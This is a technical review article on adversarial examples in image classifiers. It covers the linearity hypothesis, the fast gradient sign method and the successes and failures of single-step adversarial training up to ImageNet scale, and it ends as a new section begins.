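# Single-step adversarial training: the linearity hypothesis, the fast gradient sign method and how the defense fails

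## Adversarial examples and what was believed about them before December 2014

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In image recognition, the change can be so small that a person doesn't see it. Adversarial training defends against such inputs by creating adversarial examples during training and training the network on them with the correct labels. In the single-step form, each example requires only one gradient computation to create, which makes the method practical on large datasets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this form, and later researchers found that it can fail in several quite different ways.

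### Classifiers, gradients and perturbation budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. It has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. The notation loss(θ, x, y) means the loss with weights θ on image x with label y.

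Training and attacking both work on this one function, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out in their lecture notes. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker holds θ fixed and looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss large:

maximize loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The gradient with respect to the weights has one entry per weight, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value. If a pixel's entry is +3, brightening that pixel by a tiny amount raises the loss by about three times that amount. If the entry is negative, darkening the pixel raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients through a network, computes both gradients.

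The ℓ∞ norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. Its upper limit ε, the perturbation budget, does not restrict how many pixels change, so an attacker may change all of them by ε at once. The images within reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original, which is a cube with one dimension per pixel value. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this measure reasonable but arbitrary, because a change of ε in one corner pixel counts the same as a change of ε across the whole picture. Euclidean length, the ℓ2 norm, differs between these two cases. On an image of 28 × 28 pixels, it is ε when one pixel changes by ε and 28ε when all 784 do.

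Three datasets recur throughout this literature. MNIST has 28 × 28 grey images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. ImageNet, in the version most papers use, has more than 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Papers on MNIST scale the pixels to between 0 and 1 and state ε on that scale. Papers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually state ε out of 255, because an ordinary 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 means 8/255, or about 0.03. The common MNIST value of ε, 0.25, would be about 64/255, far more than papers allow on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that almost all MNIST pixels are either ink or no ink, so people can still easily read the altered digits.

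Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. This is a strong assumption, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that it is used to test systems against the worst-case adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A transfer attack is a black-box attack in which the attacker computes adversarial examples on a different network, without needing the target's outputs, and then tries them on the target.

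Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a named attack at a named ε. A weak attack misses some adversarial examples, which makes the network look safer than it is. Some attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so one run gives robust accuracy at every ε. Others search for any perturbation of size at most ε that changes the label, and they must be rerun for each new ε. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) puts projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps, in this second group.

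### What Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013

Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. According to NIST, two research groups demonstrated them against the linear classifiers in spam filters in 2004. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and Christian Szegedy's group independently found how to construct them with gradient-based optimization. Szegedy and six colleagues constructed them for deep image classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, posted in December 2013, and named them adversarial examples.

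They looked for the smallest perturbation r, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label l to an image, with every pixel staying in its legal range. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly. As Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, restate the method, the group solved an easier problem in its place:

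minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(θ, x + r, l), with all pixels of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c sets how much weight the size of the perturbation r gets. If c is too large, r shrinks to almost nothing and the label stays correct. If c is too small, the label changes but r is larger than necessary. The attacker therefore has to solve the problem several times while adjusting c. The group solved it each time with L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients.

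Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, published a version of the procedure that shows how much computation it can take. They put the constant on the loss term instead, started it near zero and doubled it until the attack succeeded. Then they repeatedly halved the interval between the last failure and the last success. Each trial was an L-BFGS run of up to 150 iterations, so ten trials could take 1,500 iterations, each needing at least one gradient, to produce one adversarial image.

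The optimization worked reliably. On ImageNet, people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repeated the attack on four MNIST networks with ordinary test errors between 0.9% and 2.0%, and the errors on adversarial images were between 99.6% and 100%. They had tuned c to get at least 99%, so the more informative result is how little distortion this took. The finding was especially awkward for computer vision, where researchers had been using the distance between a convolutional network's internal features to approximate how different two pictures look to a person. Two pictures could look identical to a person even though the network placed them in unrelated classes.

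Two further results mattered more for later work. The first was that adversarial examples transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made on one network often fooled others with different numbers of layers, and even networks trained on a different subset of the images, so the perturbations were not just accidents of one network's training run. An attacker could therefore fool a network without having its weights.

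Shallow softmax models were also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Such a model computes one weighted sum of the pixels for each class and converts the sums into probabilities. It has no hidden layers, so depth cannot cause its mistakes. Tabacof and Valle later confirmed the vulnerability for a logistic classifier on MNIST, although it appeared somewhat more robust than a deep convolutional network on the same digits.

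### The low-probability-pocket explanation

Szegedy and colleagues offered more an analogy than a theory to explain how a network can classify nearly every test image correctly when there is a misclassified image right beside each one. They proposed that adversarial images might be extremely improbable, so that they almost never appear in a test set, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies close to practically every test image. The space of images would then be full of tiny pockets of error, and they suggested that the high nonlinearity of deep networks made these pockets possible.

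Tanay and Griffin made the analogy concrete with a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability one, so the classifier scores perfectly on any random test set. But there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to any number, so a classifier can be highly accurate and still have adversarial examples arbitrarily close to every test case. Tanay and Griffin added that the example does not explain why training should ever produce such a strange rule.

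The idea nevertheless spread quickly. Bi (2014), in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, repeated it to a general audience in June 2014 and added that rare cases can still occur, which would matter if such classifiers were used in banking or criminal detection.

Transfer is hard to reconcile with the pocket explanation. If the pockets come from the erratic behavior of a very flexible function, two networks trained separately should have them in different places. Goodfellow and colleagues raised this objection, saying they saw no reason why several extremely nonlinear models with excess capacity should all label the same unfamiliar points in the same way. The softmax result is at least as strong an objection, since a softmax regression model divides the image space with flat boundaries and cannot form pockets.

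Gu and Rigazio also tested how large the blind spots were. They began by assuming that the blind spots were small and local, so a little random noise should move an adversarial image out of them. With noise added to its input and hidden layers, their convolutional network correctly classified somewhat more than 35% of the adversarial images. With heavy blurring, it correctly classified more than half, but its error on clean images rose from 0.9% to 4.0%. Neither treatment brought the error on adversarial images near the normal level, and they concluded that the blind spots were relatively large and continuous.

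Tabacof and Valle studied the same question more systematically. For each of their classifiers, they took 125 adversarial images, added random noise at levels from far weaker to far stronger than the original distortion, and recorded the label over 100 random draws per level. Images left the adversarial region completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the original distortion, especially on ImageNet. The regions around correctly classified originals were even more stable. These results rule out the possibility that adversarial images are isolated points, but they are weaker evidence of how wide the regions are in every direction, because in a space of thousands of dimensions random noise seldom pushes an image straight toward the nearest boundary.

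The idea of many small regions returned later in another form. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 ImageNet-sized images at once, made the classifier assign each image a class chosen in advance. If one perturbation can give n images any combination of C labels, there are Cⁿ combinations to reach, and from this count the paper estimates that each image is surrounded by roughly 10 to the power of several hundred distinct class regions. In their 2020 survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt found no fully accepted explanation for adversarial examples.

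### Training on L-BFGS examples

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to remedy the problem by keeping a pool of adversarial examples and mixing it into the ordinary training set. They perturbed the network's hidden layers as well as its input, and the hidden-layer perturbations helped more. The benefit they reported was modest regularization, meaning slightly lower error on ordinary test images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that nobody had shown, on a leading benchmark, that the procedure improved on dropout, a standard regularizer that switches off random units during training. They attribute this partly to the amount of computation needed to generate the examples, which made extensive experiments difficult.

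The price follows from the structure of the task. Training against an adversary means choosing weights that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed perturbation:

minimize over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the inner maximization. Its solution depends on θ, which changes at every update, so an example computed early in training may soon stop fooling the network. The developer therefore has to solve a new optimization problem for each image on each pass through the data.

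*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports attack times on a laptop without GPU support. L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image for a small convolutional network on MNIST and more than 50 seconds for a larger one on CIFAR-10. A single gradient-sign step took 20 milliseconds for the first network and 180 for the second. At those speeds, one pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images needs over 66 hours of attack time with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with the single step. One pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images needs about 29 days with L-BFGS and two and a half hours with the single step, and training takes many passes. Faster hardware shortens all of these times but still leaves L-BFGS more than a hundred times slower. The paper gives no L-BFGS time for ImageNet.

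Gu and Rigazio looked for a defense that required less computation. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, to turn adversarial digits back into clean ones, and it removed at least 90% of the errors. But the autoencoder and classifier together form one longer network, which was easier to attack. For the convolutional model, the average distortion needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Next they trained without adversarial examples, adding a penalty on how strongly each layer reacts to changes in the layer below. For one fully connected network, this raised the distortion needed from 0.084 to 0.107, but the attack still succeeded every time and test error rose from 1.8% to 2.3%.

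By December 2014, nobody had an explanation of adversarial examples that covered both their transfer between models and their occurrence in shallow softmax models as well as deep networks. Nor had anyone shown that training against an attack fast enough to run on every training image could serve as a defense. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed to address both gaps with the idea that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, which would make a single gradient enough to attack them.

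## The linearity hypothesis and training on fast-gradient-sign examples, December 2014

### Small changes that add up

The argument of Goodfellow and colleagues starts with a model that has no hidden layers. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products, so its score for an image x is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image shows. Because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker can also choose the best change for each pixel separately. To push the score up, the attacker brightens a pixel by ε if its weight is positive and darkens it by ε if its weight is negative. This gives

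δ = ε·sign(w), which shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The sum in parentheses is the L1 norm of the weights, written ‖w‖₁.

Suppose a classifier for MNIST digits has n = 784 inputs and weights of size m = 0.05, and that ε = 0.25. No pixel can change the score by more than 0.0125, but together the pixels can change it by 9.8. If the classifier converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a score of 5 gives a probability of 99.3%. Lowering the score by 9.8, to −4.8, reduces the probability to 0.8%.

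Random noise of the same size has little effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.25, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√n = 0.35. The chosen perturbation produces a shift √n = 28 times as large, although it changes each pixel by the same amount. This ratio grows with the number of inputs.

Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" because a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when other signals are much stronger. They also pointed out that an 8-bit image already discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range. A classifier should therefore ignore changes below that size, but a linear one with enough inputs can't, because their effects on its output add up.

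Tanay and Griffin pointed out that, although the shift grows with the number of pixels, the clean score w·x may grow just as fast, in which case a larger image is no easier to attack. They enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. The Euclidean length of the perturbation that made it misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image. The change per pixel therefore stayed about the same, and the perturbation looked no fainter on the larger digits.

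The effect of dimension depends on how well the weights match the images. In an enlarged digit, the new pixels mostly repeat their neighbors, so the weights match the image as well as before and the clean score grows with n. If the weights are unrelated to the image, the products wᵢxᵢ partly cancel, as in the coin-toss case. The clean score then grows only with √n while the worst-case shift grows with n, so the original argument holds.

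### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers had made neural networks nearly linear because linear behavior makes them easier to train. A ReLU, the most common hidden unit, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A maxout unit computes several weighted sums and outputs the largest. Both functions are made of linear pieces. The older sigmoid unit has an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends, where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls, so practitioners tune sigmoid networks to operate mostly in the steep, nearly linear middle.

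If a network is close to linear around an image, then so is its loss, and one gradient describes it well:

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so the attacker only has to maximize g·δ. This is the linear problem again, with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

δ = ε·sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full ε, however small its gradient, because the method uses only the gradient's sign. If the loss is linear inside the ε ball, no other allowed perturbation increases the loss more.

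FGSM worked on every kind of network that Goodfellow and colleagues tried. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered test images, and a maxout network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%. They also caused GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, to misclassify an image by making a change too small to see.

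"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" presented the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as evidence for the linearity hypothesis, because an attack derived from a linear approximation could succeed only if the approximation was at least roughly right. The paper also examined the network's response more directly by moving an image of a 4 varying distances along the FGSM direction and plotting the maxout network's score for each of the ten digits. The scores followed conspicuously straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of distances. A linear response predicts this pattern, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors occur in tiny pockets.

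The hypothesis could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In a linear model, a perturbation raises the loss whenever its dot product with the gradient is positive, so it doesn't need to match the gradient exactly. If separately trained networks all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, their gradients should point in similar directions, and one network's adversarial examples should fool the others into similar wrong answers.

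To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples using a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models: a softmax classifier, which is in effect linear, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a particular point. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The linear model therefore matched the deep network's mistakes more closely, but the RBF network's agreement was also well above what random choices among nine wrong digits would produce. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity did not account for all the shared errors.

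A shallow RBF network, which responds less linearly, misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. RBF networks generalize poorly, however, and when the researchers tried deeper models with enough quadratic response to resist the attack, all of them had high training error. They concluded that modern networks had been made easy to train in a way that also made them easy to mislead.

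### Adversarial logistic regression

Training against FGSM is simplest to study in logistic regression, because the attack is exact there. The label y is +1 or −1, and the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary loss is ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) is the softplus function. Softplus is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large.

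The gradient of this loss with respect to x is −y·w multiplied by a positive number, so FGSM gives δ = −εy·sign(w). For either label, that lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. Training on the worst allowed perturbation of each image therefore means minimizing the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The formula in the 2014 paper has y in front of the whole expression, which is correct only when y = +1. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) gives an equivalent form for linear models in general, with the label placed correctly. It also proves that FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly for these models, so an attacker gains nothing by taking further steps.

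The term ε‖w‖₁ looks like L1 weight decay, a standard regularizer that adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. The difference is that here the term sits inside ζ. During training, the objective pulls each weight toward zero with strength

ε × σ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

where σ is the logistic function, the slope of ζ. With weight decay, the pull is always λ.

The classifier from the earlier example has ‖w‖₁ = 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. At ε = 0.25, the attack reduces every margin by 9.8, so a clean margin of 12 becomes 2.2 and the loss is about 0.105. The pull on each weight is ε × σ(−2.2), or about 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. For an image with a clean margin of 20, the attacked margin is 10.2 and the pull is only about 0.00001. Weight decay with λ = 0.025 would pull equally hard in both cases.

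The penalty does not fade for images that the attack still flips. With b = 0, doubling every weight doubles both the clean margin and the damage. If the attack reduces a margin from 12 to 2.2, doubling the weights changes those values to 24 and 4.4, so the loss falls. If the attack reduces a margin from 8 to −1.8, the values become 16 and −3.6, so the loss rises. Scaling up the weights can't correct the second image, so the classifier has to change their relative values. If no set of weights separates the classes by enough, the penalty stays, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training would then only make the fit worse. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyzes gradient descent on this training objective in terms of the widest margin that separates the two classes once the dataset includes every allowed perturbation.

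On deeper networks, L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do. In a softmax classifier, it penalizes the weights of every class as if a single perturbation could do maximum damage to all the classes at once, which is usually impossible. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error stuck above 5%, even though it was a hundredth of the ε that worked well in adversarial training. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but didn't reduce its test error.

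### Training a deep network on FGSM examples

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues combined the loss on each clean image with the loss on its FGSM version:

α·loss(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·loss(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

They used α = 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. At each update, the developer computes g with the current weights, alters the images, and then adjusts the weights to lower the combined loss, so the adversarial examples are always up to date. Making them takes one extra gradient per image, whereas L-BFGS could need over a thousand.

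Training on FGSM examples looked like a direct remedy for two reasons. First, the FGSM example is the worst one possible for a linear model, so if networks are nearly linear, training on it should be close to training on the true worst case. Second, unlike a linear model, a deep network can represent a function that resists the attack. A linear score can't stay constant around each training image and still differ between images of different classes. The universal approximation theorem implies that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can approximate a function with both properties as closely as desired.

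As the 2014 paper notes, the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The paper does not discuss a further gap, which is that the objective uses the network's output at only two points for each image, the original and one corner of the ε ball. A low loss at both points is evidence about the rest of the ball only if the loss between and around them is close to linear, and it may not remain so as training changes the network.

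The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so gradient descent does not account for how changing the weights would change the attack's perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbations without this limitation, such as small rotations of the input and additions of the scaled gradient. These regularized the network much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

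They tested the objective on MNIST with a maxout network that already used dropout. The error rate on clean test images fell from 0.94% with dropout alone to 0.84%, or from 94 mistakes to 84 on the 10,000 test digits. To their knowledge, this was the best result for a feedforward network that had no information about which pixels were neighbors. A larger network trained in the same way averaged 0.782%.

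The effect on adversarial images was far larger:

| Network under attack | Network used to make the FGSM examples | Error rate | Average confidence in mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Same network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Trained with random noise of exactly +ε or −ε per pixel | Same network | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Trained with random noise between −ε and +ε per pixel | Same network | 90.4% | 97.8% |
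| Trained on FGSM examples | Same network | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Trained on FGSM examples | Network with ordinary training | 19.6% | Not reported |
| Ordinary training | Network trained on FGSM examples | 40.9% | Not reported |

The two noise experiments were controls. Training with noise within the same pixel limits left the network almost as vulnerable as before, so the improvement did not come merely from training on altered images. The linear argument predicts this result because the average dot product of random noise with any fixed direction is zero. Most noisy images are therefore hardly more difficult for the network than clean ones, and some are easier. FGSM instead directly constructs an image that is difficult for the network.

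Adversarial training also made the first-layer weights more localized and easier to interpret. However, the network was still overconfident when an attack succeeded, with an average confidence of 81.4% in the wrong digit.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared perturbing the input with perturbing the hidden layers. Szegedy's group had found a larger benefit from perturbing the hidden layers, but in a sigmoid network. In networks whose hidden units have no upper limit, training made the hidden values so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Perturbing the input usually worked better.

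Every adversarial error rate in the table comes from FGSM, the same attack that produced the training examples. The 17.9% figure therefore measures the network's error on only one perturbation per image, and the share of images with an adversarial example inside the ε ball could be much higher. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 could have provided an independent test. It was too slow for training, but testing would have needed only one pass through the test set, which would have taken about 11 hours at the laptop speed that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for a small MNIST network.

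An attacker who uses the network's own gradients should do at least as well as one who uses another network's. In the published results, however, examples made with another network's gradients fooled the network slightly more often, 19.6% of the time against 17.9%. Researchers later recognized this small difference as an early sign of gradient masking. They also found label leaking in the MNIST model, meaning that the pattern FGSM added to a digit could itself reveal the correct label.

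### Counting linear regions

The success of FGSM was the main evidence for the linearity hypothesis, but it was indirect. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) measured the linearity directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Each hidden unit in a ReLU network either passes its input through or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the network computes a single linear function plus a constant. When a unit switches, the network enters a new linear region, where its slope can differ.

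Their method, ExactLine, finds every such switch along a straight line between two images. Along the line from image Q to image R, the input to a first-layer unit changes steadily from q to r, so it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the way, if that lies between 0 and 1. These crossings divide the line into segments on which the first layer is linear. The method then repeats the calculation on each segment for the next layer, and so on to the output. Apart from rounding errors, this can't miss a segment, however short, as sampling points along the line can.

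Sotoudeh and Thakur examined lines from test images to FGSM images that the network classified differently. They read the hypothesis as assuming that both ends of such a line lie in the same linear region, but the lines crossed many regions. They also crossed more regions than lines of the same length in random directions, even though the FGSM direction should have shown the most linear behavior. For ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio between the two counts was 1.36 on MNIST and 1.78 on CIFAR-10.

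This refutes the assumption in its strict form, but a network can have almost the same slope in each of the many regions the line crosses. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore tested a weaker version of the assumption. They compared the gradient at the original image, the only one FGSM uses, with the gradients in all the regions along the line. The error averaged more than 250%, so a single gradient describes the network poorly even over this short distance.

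FGSM can succeed even when the linear approximation of the loss is poor. The change in the loss between x and x + δ is the average, over the line between them, of the gradient's dot product with δ. Only the gradient's component along that line contributes, so the other components can change a great deal without affecting the outcome. The component along the line can vary too, as long as the total change in the loss is large enough to change the label. The images in the experiment are examples of this, since the single step had fooled the network on every one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the 2014 observation that one step is often enough to fool an ordinary network.

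Theory supports a looser form of linearity, but only in networks with random weights, as they are before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, considered inputs with d dimensions and length √d. With high probability, the output and the length of its gradient are both of roughly constant size. The gradient also hardly changes over distances well below √d, so a step of constant length along it is enough to change the output's sign. That step is only about 1/√d as long as the input. They proved this for smooth hidden units and also for ReLUs, where the gradient jumps each time a unit switches.

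*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers, provided the layer widths are not too unequal. The part of the gradient's change that comes from abrupt switching shrinks as the layers widen, so a network can have very many linear regions and still be nearly linear overall. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the remaining limit on width and needed to show only that the network is nearly linear along the gradient. All three papers measure perturbations by Euclidean length and step along the gradient rather than its sign. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the near-linearity, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements suggest that much of it disappears in practice.

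*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) proposed the narrower hypothesis that a trained convolutional network behaves linearly only for small changes to an image, and only in the part of the image where the network recognizes an object. In the paper's measurements, this assumption produced errors orders of magnitude smaller than assuming the network is linear everywhere.

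Linearity can explain why a gradient reveals which direction changes a classifier's label, but not why that direction means nothing to a person when the images are photographs. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images with random noise in the left half and a right half that was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and separated the classes perfectly. Moving a black-and-noise image along the gradient turned its right half grey and then white, so a person would agree that its class had changed. The model had no adversarial examples, even though it was linear. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly accepts that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but attributes the choice of sensitive directions to superposition, in which a network stores more features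 than it has dimensions, causing the features to interfere with one another.

Sotoudeh and Thakur mostly found that robust networks were more linear than ordinary ones, the opposite of what we would expect if too much linearity caused the vulnerability. Along FGSM directions, ordinary networks had about three times as many linear regions per unit of distance as networks trained with DiffAI, a method that aims for provable robustness over a neighborhood of each image. Compared with networks trained on PGD examples, the median ratio was 1.48 on CIFAR-10 but 0.88 on MNIST, where the PGD-trained networks had slightly more regions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also notes that less linear classifiers are no more robust, and that some adversarial examples violate local linearity.

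*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises another problem for the linear theory, which is that multi-step attacks work better than single-step attacks. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so recomputing it after a small step gives the attacker no new information. If a network's gradient changes within the ε ball, however, the attacker can use each new gradient to adjust the attack's direction and find adversarial examples that FGSM misses.

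## ImageNet scale, label leaking and defeat by iterative attacks, 2015 to 2016

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Goodfellow and colleagues remarked in 2014 that one could read their training objective as a game against an adversary. In November 2015, *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues) and *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban) built on that reading by writing the goal explicitly as a min-max problem, in which training minimizes the loss that the adversary maximizes. Shaham and colleagues took this form from robust optimization, which looks for solutions that stay good when the data vary within a known range. Both groups left clean images out of the objective.

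Huang and colleagues also gave a justification for training on adversarial examples. If δ* is the perturbation that maximizes the loss on an image x, then under mild conditions the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*. The developer can therefore find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights as usual. This partly addresses a concern from 2014 that gradient descent ignores how the attack changes when the weights change, because at a true maximum that change does not affect the gradient. The result does not cover perturbations that only approximately maximize the loss.

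Both groups stated the right problem, but they approximated the maximum by linearizing the loss, as earlier work had. Shaham and colleagues called the exact inner maximization intractable in general. Each of their updates took one step on the images to increase the loss and one step on the weights to reduce it. With an ℓ∞ limit, the step on the images is FGSM. With a Euclidean limit, it follows the gradient itself, and with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, it alters a single pixel. Huang and colleagues mostly used the Euclidean limit.

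Huang and colleagues' tests relied on the same linear approximation. On MNIST, they allowed perturbations of Euclidean length 1.5. If spread evenly, that is about 0.054 per pixel, roughly a fifth of the 0.25 used in 2014. In their strongest attack, they linearized the network's output probabilities, estimated the distance to each wrong class, and moved the image toward the nearest one. A small convolutional network scored 50.1% under this attack after ordinary training, 90.4% after training with the 2014 method and 96.3% after training with theirs. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of length 0.5, a larger network's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.0%.

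One of their control results makes the CIFAR-10 figure hard to interpret. A batch normalization layer rescales each hidden unit's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of images. Adding batch normalization to the network trained without adversarial examples raised its accuracy under the strongest attack from 41.0% to 73.8%. Since a routine training aid can make the attack this much less effective, accuracy under that attack is probably a poor measure of robustness.

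Shaham and colleagues began with 1,203 adversarial examples that all fooled an ordinary MNIST network. After they retrained the network with the ℓ∞ version of their method, it classified 80.0% of these correctly. The retrained CIFAR-10 network classified 65.0% of 1,712 such examples correctly. Accuracy on clean test images rose slightly on both datasets. They then made new FGSM examples against each retrained network, and these also fooled it less often.

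Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that this last test could not be reliable. Shaham and colleagues had reported about 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 with pixels between 0 and 1. But every pixel value lies within 0.5 of middle gray, so an attacker allowed to change each pixel by 0.7 can turn any digit into the same uniformly gray image. A classifier has to give that image a single label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most about 10%, and FGSM had missed most of the adversarial examples.

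### The ImageNet recipe

Before November 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets. That month, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They used Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google. Its top prediction was correct for 78.4% of the validation images (top-1 accuracy), and its top five predictions included the correct class for 94.0%.

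They trained on 50 machines, each with a batch of 32 images. At every update, each machine took 16 images from its batch and replaced them with adversarial versions computed from the current weights. The 2014 method had kept both versions of every image. The loss for a batch was

[sum of the 16 clean losses + 0.3 × sum of the 16 adversarial losses] / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

Because of the factor 0.3, adversarial images carried 23% of the total weight, compared with half in 2014. The network trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 updates and on mixed batches for about 140,000 more. That comes to roughly 110 million adversarial images, far too many to generate with L-BFGS.

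Kurakin and colleagues recommended mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch because Inception v3 uses batch normalization. Accuracy on clean images was 77.6% when 16 of the 32 images in a batch were adversarial and 76.3% when all 32 were. Accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 16 hardly changed, so including clean images seemed to have no drawback. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, reached the opposite conclusion when they trained on a 30-step attack and tested with a 2,000-step one. Their network scored 20.9% with mixed batches and 39.2% without clean images, a gap that a single-step test could not have revealed. Clean and adversarial images produce quite different averages inside the network, so one set of normalization statistics fits neither well. When Xie and Yuille gave each kind its own normalization layers, accuracy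 with mixed batches recovered to 38.3%.

Kurakin and colleagues drew a separate ε at random for each adversarial image, between 0 and 16 (out of 255) with small values more likely, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value. This should have been alarming, since a network that resists every perturbation up to size 16 must also resist every perturbation up to size 8. A network that handles steps of size 16 but not of size 8 has learned to cope with one particular kind of altered image without becoming stable around the original.

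### A single step toward the least likely class

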